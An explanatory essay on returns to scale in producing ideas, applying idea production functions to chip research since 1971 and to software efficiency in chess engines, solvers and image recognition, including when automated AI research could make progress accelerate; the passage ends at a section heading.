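# Returns to scale in producing ideas: one research programme compared with a whole economy

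## What returns to scale mean when the product is ideas

Returns to scale describe how much a producer's output grows when it increases all its inputs. If a bakery doubles its ovens, flour and staff and bakes twice as many loaves, its returns are constant. If it bakes fewer than that, its returns are diminishing, and if it bakes more, they are increasing. Growth economists use the same terms for research, where the inputs are scientists, laboratories and computers and the product is new technical knowledge.

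A single research programme, such as one laboratory's work on AI algorithms, often gets less than twice the progress from twice the effort. Colleagues duplicate each other's work, the easy discoveries are made first, and the number of computers may not grow with the staff. In a whole economy, better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, laboratories and computers, and these speed up the search for still better technology. So the economy's growth can accelerate even if each laboratory gets poor returns. Whether it does depends on how fast discoveries get harder and how much production depends on inputs that investment can't increase, such as land.

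### Rival and nonrival inputs

Only one workshop can use a lathe at a time, but a thousand can follow the same technical drawing. Economists call the lathe a rival input and the drawing a nonrival one. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) builds a theory of growth on this difference. It treats technology as a set of instructions for combining raw materials, whose defining property is that people can reuse them indefinitely once someone has paid to write them. A design costs almost nothing to copy and outlives its designer, whereas a skill such as addition costs as much to teach to a second person as to the first and is lost when its owner dies.

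Romer derived increasing returns from nonrivalry using the replication argument. Suppose a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. It can double its output by building an identical factory and hiring another 100 workers, using the same design. Doubling the rival inputs alone is therefore enough to double output.

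Now suppose the firm also doubles the engineering, and the 20,000 hours yield a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories and workers can make. The two factories ship 200,000 of these drives, which together hold three times the original storage. The returns to research are rather poor here, since doubling the engineering increases each drive's capacity by only half. Total returns are still increasing, because the improvement applies to every drive from both factories.

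Let output be F(A, X), where A stands for the nonrival inputs and X for all the rival ones. Replication gives F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). If improving A raises output, then F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X). X has to include every rival input, because a country that doubles its factories but cannot double its land will less than double its output at a given level of technology. Romer's argument concerns what would happen if every rival input doubled, so it holds whether or not anyone can double them. However, inputs that stay fixed greatly affect the pace of growth.

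### The idea production function

In Romer's own model the growth rate of technology is proportional to the amount of research. A growing population would then supply ever more researchers and push growth ever higher, as Jones (1998), in *Growth*, pointed out in a review of such models. The twentieth century saw no such acceleration. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, had already raised this objection, using data from industrialised economies, and had proposed a modified model that fits them. At its centre is an idea production function, an equation linking the rate of technical progress to research input and to the level that the technology has already reached:

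dA/dt = θ · I^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of a technology. For a chip it might be calculations per second per dollar, for a program the results it gets from a given amount of computing, and for an economy its total factor productivity, meaning output per unit of combined labour and capital. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the amount by which A rises per unit of time. I is the research input, and θ is a constant that sets the units. Dividing both sides by A turns the equation into one about percentages:

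growth rate of A = θ · I^λ / A^β

The duplication exponent λ determines how much progress increases with research effort at a given moment. Doubling the number of researchers doubles this year's progress if λ = 1, but increases it by only about 41% if λ = 0.5, because some teams work on the same idea and others wait on the same experiment.

λ may differ between machines and people. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give two reasons why it might be higher for AI researchers. An AI system can become larger and better integrated, while a human workforce can only become more numerous. A laboratory can also run many copies of its best system, whereas a country that sends more people into research may have to draw on less able ones. But Trammell and Korinek add that λ might be lower if experiments have to be done in sequence, because that limits what extra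 effort at any one time can achieve.

The difficulty exponent β governs how fast ideas get harder to find. At unchanged effort, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. Values between 0 and 1 describe a mixed situation in which past discoveries still help, so that a team of constant size adds a little more to A each year than it did the year before, but not enough to keep up the same percentage. Above 1, even the absolute steps shrink. Romer's model is the case λ = 1 and β = 0, where nothing ever gets harder. (Jones's symbol for 1 − β is φ, which is unrelated to the fixed-factor share that also goes by that letter.)

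### How r is measured

For most purposes, only the ratio of the two exponents matters. This ratio, r = λ/β, is the returns to research, and we can estimate it without knowing either exponent.

Suppose that research input and technology both grow at steady percentage rates, g_I and g_A. If the growth rate of A is constant, then I^λ / A^β must be constant too. The numerator grows at the rate λ · g_I and the denominator at β · g_A, so these must be equal, and rearranging gives

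r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

An industry whose research input grows by 5% a year while its technology improves by 4% a year has an r of 0.8.

When research input grows at the rate n, technology growth tends to settle at r · n. If technology gets ahead of this steady path, A^β outgrows I^λ and progress slows; if it falls behind, progress speeds up. This leads to Jones's best-known conclusion, that long-run growth depends on population growth when the researchers are people, because their number cannot outgrow the population for ever. A subsidy that moves more people into research raises the level of income but does not change its long-run growth rate.

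Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) survey estimation methods in *Estimating Idea Production*. They call dividing the growth rates the naive method and recommend it only for rough work. It can be badly wrong when growth is not steady. If a team of constant size keeps improving its technology, but ever more slowly, its input growth is zero, so the division gives infinity whatever the true r is. Real cases are milder, but for one chess program the naive method gives about three times the estimate from a fuller statistical fit.

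Fitting the equation to the whole history of a technology is better, when that history exists. Estimating the three unknowns (λ, β and θ) requires at least four observations of A, and more when there are random fluctuations, but many fields have only one or two. Even a good record may let us estimate r but not λ and β separately, since λ = 0.4 with β = 0.5 gives the same ratio as λ = 1 with β = 1.25.

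Deciding what to count is a harder problem. The research input to chess programs could be the people who work on the leading engines, or everyone who works on game-playing software. As Erdil and colleagues observe, the narrow count can grow much faster in a young field, because it starts from a lower base, and a faster-growing input means a lower r. But if a program improved partly because its developers had more computing power for experiments, an analyst who counts only the developers will credit them with all of the progress and put r too high. A is also hard to measure, because nobody observes efficiency directly. A new algorithm may save far more computing on large problems than on small ones, and then any single number for A depends on which problems are averaged. These problems can change the estimates substantially, and better statistics will not remove them.

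### Three quantities that go by the name of returns

People who disagree about "returns to research" are sometimes talking about different quantities. λ measures how much more progress a laboratory makes in a given year if it has twice the staff that year.

r is about effort over time. Erdil and colleagues solve the equation and show that the increase in A^β over any period is proportional to the accumulated sum of I^λ. Once the starting level has become negligible, a programme that had always had twice the research input would therefore have reached a technology 2^r times as good. With r = 0.8 that is 1.74 times as good, which is diminishing returns by any ordinary standard.

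Production of goods has constant returns to the rival inputs, by the replication argument, whatever the values of λ and r. If r = 0.8, an economy that has always been twice as large as another, with twice the workers, machines, land and research, has technology 1.74 times as good. It applies that technology to twice the rival inputs, so it makes about 3.5 times as much. This economy has diminishing returns in research, constant returns in its factories and increasing returns overall, so an r below 1 does not show that an economy as a whole has diminishing returns.

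### When progress accelerates

So far, research input (I) has come from outside the equation. Growth can accelerate on its own only if A feeds back into I, and how it does so matters a great deal.

Consider a programme in which AI systems do the research on AI software. An algorithm is nonrival, so every chip in a data centre can run the improved version at once. If the new version needs half the computing power per task, the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Research input is then I = A · C, where C is the stock of compute, the computing power on which the researchers run. Substituting this into the idea production function gives

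growth rate of A = θ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, the growth rate rises as A rises only if λ is greater than β, which means r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but at a falling percentage rate.

The condition also has an intuitive explanation. A 1% gain in software efficiency supplies 1% more research input, which eventually supports r% better technology. Each round of this loop therefore turns a 1% gain into an r% gain, so r can be called the loop strength. If r is greater than 1, each round produces a larger gain than the one before.

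*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) extends this condition to more complicated systems using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. For each chain of steps through which a technology's level affects its own rate of improvement, the paper multiplies the elasticities along the chain. It then adds the results for all the chains, and growth accelerates if the total is above 1. In the software case, A affects dA/dt directly, with elasticity 1 − β, and through AI researchers, with elasticity λ. Growth therefore accelerates if 1 − β + λ > 1, which simplifies to λ > β, as before.

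An economy has a further channel, because better technology also pays for more equipment. Let φ be the fixed-factor share, the share of production owed to inputs that do not grow when output grows. The remaining share, 1 − φ, belongs to reproducible inputs, the machines and computers that output can buy. Call their stock K. Leaving out constants, output is

Y = A · K^(1−φ)

A 1% gain in technology, A, raises output by 1% at once. If the economy invests a constant share of its output, the stock of equipment, K, eventually rises by 1% too, which raises output by another (1 − φ)%. This leads to more investment, and so on. In total, output rises by 1 + (1 − φ) + (1 − φ)² + … = 1/φ percent. If φ is one half, for example, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises both output and the stock of equipment by 2%.

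If research input is something that output can buy, it too rises in proportion to A^(1/φ), and the idea production function becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ/φ − β)

This rises with A if λ/φ is greater than β, that is, if r is above φ. Trammell and Korinek derive this condition by treating the capital stock as proportional to output. Erdil and colleagues let capital build up gradually from investment and arrive at the same threshold. Below the threshold, growth in their model slows to that of a power of time. Above it, growth is explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising and the quantities become infinite after a finite time. No real quantity does that, but the result shows that nothing inside the model stops the acceleration.

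The two thresholds are closely related. A programme on fixed compute is like an economy with φ = 1, where improvements lead only to further improvements and not to more inputs. The threshold falls with φ, which can be well below 1. Trammell and Korinek put capital's present share of income at about a third, so φ is about two-thirds if labour is a fixed factor. They put the share of natural resources below 5%, which would be φ if only natural resources were fixed. Most of the possible disagreement about whether a given r is high enough comes from where φ lies between those two figures.

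The condition r > φ applies only if money can buy research input. When the researchers are people, a richer economy can raise their salaries without gaining any more researchers, so the extra output doesn't lead to more research. AI researchers could make such a difference to growth partly because a firm can buy the chips they run on. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with two feedback channels. Technological progress feeds further progress across different fields of research, and output finances further research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if the two channels together overcome the diminishing returns to ideas, so neither has to be strong enough by itself.

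### A worked example

Take λ = 1 and β = 1.25, so that r = 0.8. These are convenient numbers, not an estimate for any particular technology.

With research input fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−1.25), so each doubling of A multiplies that rate by 2^(−1.25), or 0.42. If AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of compute, the exponent becomes 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 0.84. Progress still slows, since r is below 1, but much more gradually. If the stock of compute also rises by 0.5% for each 1% gain in A, perhaps because better software earns money that buys chips, research input is proportional to A^1.5. The exponent is then 1.5 − 1.25 = +0.25, and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 1.19.

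The time that a doubling takes changes by the inverse of these factors, and over several doublings the differences become very large.

| Research input | Growth rate after each doubling of A | Time for the eleventh doubling, if the first takes one year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | × 0.42 | about 5,800 years |
| AI researchers on fixed compute | × 0.84 | 5.7 years |
| AI researchers, compute up 0.5% per 1% gain in A | × 1.19 | about 9 weeks |

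In the last row, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them would add up to only about 6.3 years.

The turning point is a 0.25% rise in compute for each 1% gain in A. Research input then rises by 1.25%, which exactly offsets a β of 1.25, and growth is exponential. If compute rises by more than that, growth accelerates. The same example fits the condition for an economy. A 1.5% rise in research input for each 1% gain in technology corresponds to a φ of two-thirds, and the 1.25% rise at the turning point corresponds to a φ of 0.8, which equals r.

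A fairly small amount of extra compute for each software improvement makes the difference between slowing and acceleration here. The programme's own returns are the same in all three rows, so anyone who measured r = 0.8 and concluded that progress must fizzle out would be right about the first two rows but wrong about the last.

In each case, the ratio r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but not how quickly. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, r is again 0.8 and the turning point is again 0.25%, but the factors for the two cases with AI researchers are 0.93 and 1.07, much closer to steady growth. A speedup or slowdown can therefore become noticeable much sooner in one technology than in another with the same r.

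### When one input holds up the rest

All of these formulas multiply powers of the inputs together, which implies an assumption about how easily one input can replace another. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which producers shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose that one unit of labour and one unit of compute, with equal weight, produce one unit of research, and that compute then grows a hundredfold while labour stays the same. If the two are perfect substitutes, research rises to about 50 units. If the elasticity is 1, as multiplying powers assumes, it rises to 10. If the elasticity is 0.5, it rises to just under 2 and cannot reach 2 however much compute is added. Whenever the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits output in this way. Trammell and Korinek report that the elasticity between capital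 and labour in today's economy is no greater than 1. Possible scarce inputs in AI research, according to Cunningham and colleagues, include human labour, data, and the compute needed for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers themselves. If one of these is hard to replace, the exponents in the formulas are no longer constant. A feedback loop can then be strong enough to accelerate progress for a while, but weaken as the other inputs grow relative to the scarce one.

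## Computer chips since 1971

Compute is one of the inputs that could limit AI research, and how much of it a laboratory can afford depends on the firms that design and make chips. Their best-known achievement is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The industry kept this going by spending more and more on research, and an estimate of r depends on how much that spending grew.

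### Counting the researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) made such an estimate for 1971 to 2014. Their technology, A, is the number of transistors on a processor chip, which they assumed grew at a steady 35% a year, compounded continuously. At that rate, the count rises 41% from one year to the next and doubles every two years.

In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research input by first adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment around the world. Conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba also do research on other things, so only part of their spending was counted, in proportion to the semiconductor share of their patents. Dividing the total by the average income of American men with a university degree gave the number of "effective researchers". Clancy,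 in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, explains this as the number of people the firms could have hired if they had spent the whole research budget on salaries. The count therefore includes spending on laboratory equipment and materials, converted into people at the same rate, but not the cost of building factories.

On this count the number of effective researchers rose 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Dividing the technology's growth rate by that of effective researchers gives r = 35/6.8, or about 5. Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1, so they report the inverse, a β of 0.2. This naive method is safer here than in most fields because transistor counts grew steadily.

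### Why research productivity fell so fast

Research productivity in chips (the growth rate of the technology divided by the number of effective researchers) halved about every ten years. That seems hard to reconcile with an r of 5, the highest in any field that Bloom and colleagues studied, leaving aside one measure of cotton research on which productivity rose.

Research productivity falls at the rate β · g_A, so a field that advances quickly also uses up its easy ideas quickly. In chips, β is small but g_A is very large. After each doubling of the transistor count, the industry needs only about 15% more researchers to make the next doubling in the same time. But it made more than 21 doublings in 43 years, and 15% compounded that many times gives roughly the 18-fold increase in researchers.

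Corn makes a useful contrast. Yields grew by only about 1.4% a year, while research productivity fell by 6% to 10% a year, depending on which research Bloom and colleagues counted. These figures imply a β between 4.5 and 7.2. If corn yields doubled, keeping up the same percentage growth would take somewhere between 23 and 147 times as many researchers. (The same method gives a β of more than 3 for the United States economy.)

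Firms kept spending heavily on chip research even though its productivity was falling fast. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips grew quickly enough to make the spending worthwhile, because so many industries can use them.

Whether ideas about chips became harder to find depends partly on what "harder" means. Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over the period, so an effective researcher in 2014 added about 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year as one in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the rule and to describe anything less as "harder". For a feedback loop, however, percentages are the right measure, because doubling compute doubles the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run, whether it started with a thousand or a million.

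### Other counts give other values

Bloom and colleagues added up the spending in several ways, and the blog Nintil later counted it again firm by firm. The table shows the r calculated from each total, always using 35% growth in transistors.

| Research input | Period | Rise in effective researchers | Growth a year | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm weighted by the semiconductor share of its patents | 1971–2014 | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
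| The same, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 1971–2014 | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Baseline | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Broad count, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 1971–2014 | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| TSMC and equipment makers (Nintil) | 1995–2015 | 8-fold | 10.5% | 3.3 |
| Intel alone | 1971–2014 | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The last row deserves little weight. Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so a count of Intel alone mostly reflects its growth from a small firm into a very large one.

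Nintil's row counts only the equipment makers and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other firms to sell. Nintil excluded Intel because its spending dominates the later totals, and excluded the remaining firms because it doubted that some of them had ever worked at the frontier of transistor density. On this count, effective researchers rose 8.1-fold in 20 years, compared with 8-fold in 43 years in the first row. Nintil took the two results as agreeing, but research effort grew more than twice as fast in the recount, which brings r down from 7.3 to 3.3.

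The choice of wage series matters less. In *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) repeated the calculation with two other deflators, and either one raises r for transistor counts from 5 to about 6.

The appendix also uses a different measure of output, the total factor productivity of the American semiconductor industry from 1975 to 2011. With the same two deflators, β is 0.3, so r is about 3. This is probably the best reply to the complaint that transistor counts ignore the rising cost of factories. A firm can double the transistors on a chip and still gain little if the new plant costs twice as much. Total factor productivity counts plant and machinery among the inputs, so it rises less when they become more expensive. The correction is imperfect because the prices of chipmaking equipment may not fully reflect improvements in what it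 can do.

For AI, the most relevant measure of output is computation per dollar, because laboratories need calculations rather than transistors themselves. According to Nintil, transistor counts kept rising exponentially while growth in computation per dollar and single-thread speed slowed, so r over recent decades would be lower on either of those two measures than on transistor counts.

Prices complicate this. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2018) reports that when progress was fastest, in the 1990s, the price of a chip of constant quality fell by more than half every year. That is at least twice the pace of Moore's law, and if research grew at its average rate in those years, r would have been above 10. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, investigated why the decline slowed after 2001. Data from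 the late 1990s alone would have made returns look very high, and such swings in the rate of price decline may come partly from profit margins rather than research.

### What the past rate takes for granted

Chipmakers did not do all of this research themselves. Flamm, an economist who studies the industry, describes how Moore's prediction turned into a formal roadmap that coordinated chipmakers with their customers and their suppliers of equipment and materials. The baseline count includes equipment makers but omits some relevant work, such as progress in other branches of materials science. Bloom and colleagues point out that such help would make chip research look more productive, so it can't explain why productivity fell. They are right, but the uncounted research can still distort r. If it grew faster than the counted research, total input grew by more than 6.8% a year and r is below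 5; if it grew more slowly, r is above 5.

Computers were the research aid that improved fastest. Engineers design and simulate chips on machines that contain earlier chips, and dividing a research budget by wages counts the money spent on these machines but not their growing power. As an illustration, if compute made up a tenth of research input and a dollar bought 35% more of it each year, research input would have grown about 3.5 percentage points faster, at 10.3% a year, and r would be 3.4. Part of the measured return would then come from a feedback loop in which earlier chips were already helping engineers improve later ones.

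Another correction works in the opposite direction, because semiconductor firms also pursue goals other than density in their research, such as lower energy use, and the share of such work may have grown. Clancy calculates that density's share of the research would have had to fall from 100% to about 5% to explain the whole decline in productivity, which he finds hard to believe. A smaller shift is quite plausible. If the share had halved, the relevant research would have risen 9-fold instead of 18-fold, and r would be almost 7.

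An r of 5 also covers all research inputs together, but AI researchers would at first replace only the human ones. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, start from a similar figure of about 5 for computation per dollar and assume that human thinking makes up 60% of the input to hardware research. A 1% increase in thinking alone then raises total input by 0.6%, so r for thinking alone is about 3. On the same assumption, the values in the table become 1.5 to 4.4, all above 1, the threshold for accelerating progress. But if more thinking can't easily replace test runs and laboratory equipment, the 60% share would shrink as the number of AI researchers grew.

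The most serious doubt is that transistors can't shrink for ever, so an average over 43 years is weak evidence about a technology nearing its physical limits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use their judgement to adjust their figure of 3. They double it to about 6 because more compute also allows firms to train more capable models, then cut it to about 4 because the easiest improvements have gone. They make a further, unquantified cut, without data, in deference to experts who think the present type of chip is approaching fundamental limits. They still expect r to be comfortably above 1, and put the chance that better chip technology could sustain accelerating progress by itself at very roughly 65%.

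Keeping Moore's law going requires research effort to double about every ten years if r is 5, and every two years if r is 1. If research kept growing by 6.8% a year while transistor counts took three years to double, r would settle at about 3.4. The kind of slowdown people usually mean by "the end of Moore's law" would therefore leave r well above 1.

### Hardware efficiency today

Since 2023 the computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI, a research group, derived this rate from the sales and prices of 24 kinds of chip. Its dashboard, *Trends in AI* (2026), showed the same rate in November 2026. The comparable figure for Moore's law is the year-on-year 41%, not the 35%, so AI chips are improving slightly faster than transistor counts did.

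Three years is a short record, and growth was uneven. Computing power per dollar grew only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation. The 49% therefore reflects both the invention of better chips and the pace at which customers adopt them. A longer comparison gives much the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of 49% a year over nine years.

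The measure adjusts for the length of the numbers that a chip handles, so switching to shorter numbers does not by itself count as an improvement. But it uses the peak speed on the specification sheet, which real programs seldom reach. Like Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a longer series, it also counts only the purchase price and leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. If these costs fall more slowly than chip prices, the compute that a laboratory can afford to run on a constant budget grows by less than 49% a year.

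Growth of 49% a year is equivalent to a continuously compounded rate of 40%. If research effort is still growing at 6.8% a year, r is about 6, and at the 10.5% from Nintil's count, it is just under 4. Both estimates use research growth rates from an earlier period. A boom in AI spending may well have raised research growth since then, which would make r lower.

### AI as a chip designer

AI already does some of this research. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a program that learns by trial and error where to place the large blocks of a circuit on a chip. Google later named it AlphaChip and used it for several generations of TPUs, the chips Google uses to train and run its models. Other chip-design specialists disputed whether it outperforms conventional layout software. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose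 changes to computer code and an automatic test keeps the best ones. AlphaEvolve found some unnecessary bits in a circuit for multiplying matrices, and Google adopted the simpler version for a forthcoming TPU.

Both programs help engineers arrange transistors. Making the transistors smaller or cheaper also takes new machines, new materials and test runs in a factory. It is also hard to tell how much AI has contributed so far. Epoch AI's price data cannot measure the value of a better layout. In that data, a dollar buys about 2.5 times as much computing power when spent on Google's TPU v6e as on Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the GB300 at what Nvidia charges its customers, so the gap includes Nvidia's profit margin.

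### A gain for every buyer of compute

A better chess program benefits its users, but a chip with twice the performance per dollar lets everyone who buys compute do twice as much with the same money. Chess programmers can test more ideas, AI laboratories can train larger models, and the firms developing the next generation of chips can run more simulations or more AI systems that do research. More efficient hardware therefore raises research input in many programmes at once and multiplies each one's gains from better software.

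These benefits arrive more slowly than those of software. A laboratory can install a better algorithm on all its machines within days, but it benefits from a better chip design only after someone has made and bought the new chips. If a laboratory with a constant budget replaces a fifth of its chips each year, a single doubling of performance per dollar raises its compute by only 20% in the first year and takes five years to double it. (Building more chip factories would also add compute, but that requires investment rather than a better design.) While Nvidia has few competitors, it can also keep part of the gain by raising its prices as its chips improve.

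## Software run on fixed hardware: chess engines, solvers and image recognition

A program may run faster than it did twenty years ago because its programmers found better methods or because it runs on a faster chip. When the old and new versions run on the same machine, any gain comes from the software, so the comparison isolates the progress of a single research programme about as well as any method can. Erdil and colleagues used software records, some of them from such comparisons, to estimate r for a chess engine, two kinds of problem solver and image recognition.

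### What a fixed machine removes

A linear program is a planning problem, such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule, in which costs and constraints are weighted sums. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran solvers from both ends of that period on one desktop computer. For each problem, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. The new solvers were about 9 times faster on linear programs and about 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Computers had also become about 20 times faster, so replacing both the solver and the computer would have made linear programs about 180 times faster to solve and mixed-integer programs about 1,000 times faster.

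These averages are rough. There were 149 mixed-integer problems that no old program could solve within a day, so the speedup on those is unknown. On the other hand, the new programs had an advantage because developers had tuned them on well-known test problems and they could use eight processor cores, while most of the old ones used one.

The choice of fixed machine also matters. Logic solvers are programs that look for a way to make a complicated formula true. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old and new solvers on both an old and a new computer, and counted how many of 200 problems each solved within 15 minutes.

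| | Best old solver (1996–2003) | Best new solver (2016–2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer from 1999 | 73 | 106 |
| Computer from 2019 | 93 | 195 |

New algorithms on the old computer solved slightly more problems than old algorithms on the new computer. But the new algorithms solved only 33 more problems than the old ones on the 1999 machine, compared with 102 more on the 2019 machine, partly because programmers write for the machines they have. *cuPDLPx* (2025), a linear programming solver designed for graphics processors, is an extreme case. None of the leading solvers used graphics processors in 2020, and cuPDLPx would have no advantage on a computer from 2001 because it couldn't run on one.

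The image recognition models were not run on a common machine. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, took 124 models tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and related each model's accuracy to its training compute, its number of training images and its year. They attributed any improvement over the years, at equal compute and data, to better algorithms. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, instead fixed one level of accuracy, reached in 2012, and found that the compute needed to match it halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that an easier or harder target could change that pace by a factor of about ten.

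The best record is for Stockfish, a free chess engine that volunteers have updated frequently since 2013. Its developers measure each version's strength in Elo, a rating scale on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. Erdil and colleagues converted Elo into efficiency using the project's own data on faster computers, which imply that doubling the computation adds about 99 Elo. They therefore count a version that is 99 Elo stronger on the same machine as twice as efficient.

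That exchange rate is for long games, in which a 1% speed-up adds 1.43 Elo. In short games it adds 2.10, according to *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), a copy of the project's measurements. The rate has to come from games of the same length as those used for the ratings, because applying the short-game rate to the same ratings would reduce the estimate of r by about a third.

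### The estimates

Erdil and colleagues measured research input for Stockfish by counting the tests of proposed changes completed each day. In the other fields, they counted the people who had published papers on the subject. The chess range below is calculated from the standard error.

| Software | Growth in efficiency | Simple ratio of growth rates | Fitted r (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, since 2013 | 55% a year | 2.4 | 0.83 (0.6–1.1) |
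| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | doubled every 9 months | 1.5 | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Logic solvers, 1997–2018 | doubled every 2 years | 4.2 | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | doubled every 6.3 years | 1.5 | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

Only the range for logic solvers lies entirely above 1, and it rests on the weakest evidence. Fichte and colleagues counted problems solved and did not measure speed. Erdil and colleagues inferred that efficiency doubled every two years by combining Fichte's finding, that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, with Moore's law. But Moore's law implies a thousandfold gain in twenty years, whereas Koch and colleagues found that new machines ran old solvers only about 20 times faster. If logic solvers gained that little from hardware, and the same amount from algorithms, their efficiency doubled every 4.6 years and the simple ratio falls from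 4.2 to 1.8.

The linear programming figure also does not hold for mixed-integer problems, which are closely related and often solved by the same programs. With the same count of researchers, the 50-fold gain on mixed-integer problems would give a simple ratio of 2.7 instead of 1.5. Hernandez and Brown report a much faster pace for commercial mixed-integer solvers, a doubling every 13 months over 21 years.

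### From growth rates to a fitted model

The simple ratio greatly overstates returns to scale for Stockfish because the engine had not settled into steady growth. Testing grew by 23% a year, which, given the fitted exponents, can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run. The engine improved much faster than that, probably because large-scale testing was new in 2013 and many improvements were still easy to find.

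Regression uses the whole series instead of two averages. Taking logarithms of the idea production function gives a linear equation:

log(growth rate of A) = log θ + λ · log I − β · log A

Ordinary regression can then estimate λ and β from a series of observations. It fails if A stands still or falls, even briefly, because the growth of A is then zero or negative and has no logarithm. The estimates are also less precise when A and I rise together. If their logarithms have a correlation of 0.9, a hundred observations pin down the separate exponents only as precisely as 19 uncorrelated ones would. Erdil and colleagues explain this method but do not use it for their own estimates.

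The preferred method adds a random term to the equation, so research input determines how much A^β rises on average over a period, but the actual rise can be larger or smaller. For Stockfish, the random term has to allow for rare jumps, because the engine improved abruptly in 2020, when it began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. A computer then searches for the parameter values that make the observed record most probable. These are λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which give an r of 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15.

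Erdil and colleagues checked whether testing matters by fitting a second version of the model with λ set to zero. The version in which testing matters fits the full record significantly better (p = 0.004). When they fitted both versions to the first 80% of the record, the version with testing predicted the rest only slightly better. The estimate could also be wrong in either direction if volunteers donate more computer time when the engine is improving quickly, because progress would then be partly causing the testing.

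The other three fields have only one average growth rate each, which is too little for this kind of fit. Erdil and colleagues instead assumed a deliberately wide 90% range for r, from 0.03 to 37, and used the single observation to narrow it. The resulting ranges in the table are far narrower, but one observation is not enough to test whether the equation fits. The estimates also depend on the rate of progress implied by the starting assumptions. When actual progress is much slower than that rate, the estimate of r tends to fall, because stronger diminishing returns would explain the shortfall.

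### When the research input is wrong

Measuring the input badly can distort the estimate of r. Suppose a program's efficiency grows by a steady 40% a year while the number of developers grows by 20%. Counting only developers gives an r of 2. But suppose half the research budget pays developers and the other half pays for computers to run experiments, and this computing grows by 60% a year. Cunningham and colleagues show that growth in total research effort is the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by spending. Here that is 40%, so r is 1. This is exactly the threshold for acceleration on fixed compute, whereas counting only developers put r well above it.

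The image recognition estimate is vulnerable to this error because it counts authors but not their computers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) objects that estimates for AI in general come from years in which compute grew rapidly, so they may credit research effort with gains that only larger computers made possible. The image recognition estimate of r could also be too low, because Erdil and colleagues counted only authors working on both computer vision and deep learning, the use of large neural networks. Their simple ratio implies that this group grew by about 64% a year. A broader count of vision researchers would probably have grown more slowly and given a higher r.

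The solver estimates rely on counts of academic authors, which may leave out company developers who never published a paper. Koch and colleagues tested mostly commercial programs and did not know exactly which features the companies had added. Company teams have multiplied since then, and *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists Alibaba, Huawei and Lenovo among the recent entrants. If such teams grow faster than the number of academic authors, estimates of r based on author counts will be too high.

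### Fixed hardware in the test, growing hardware in the research

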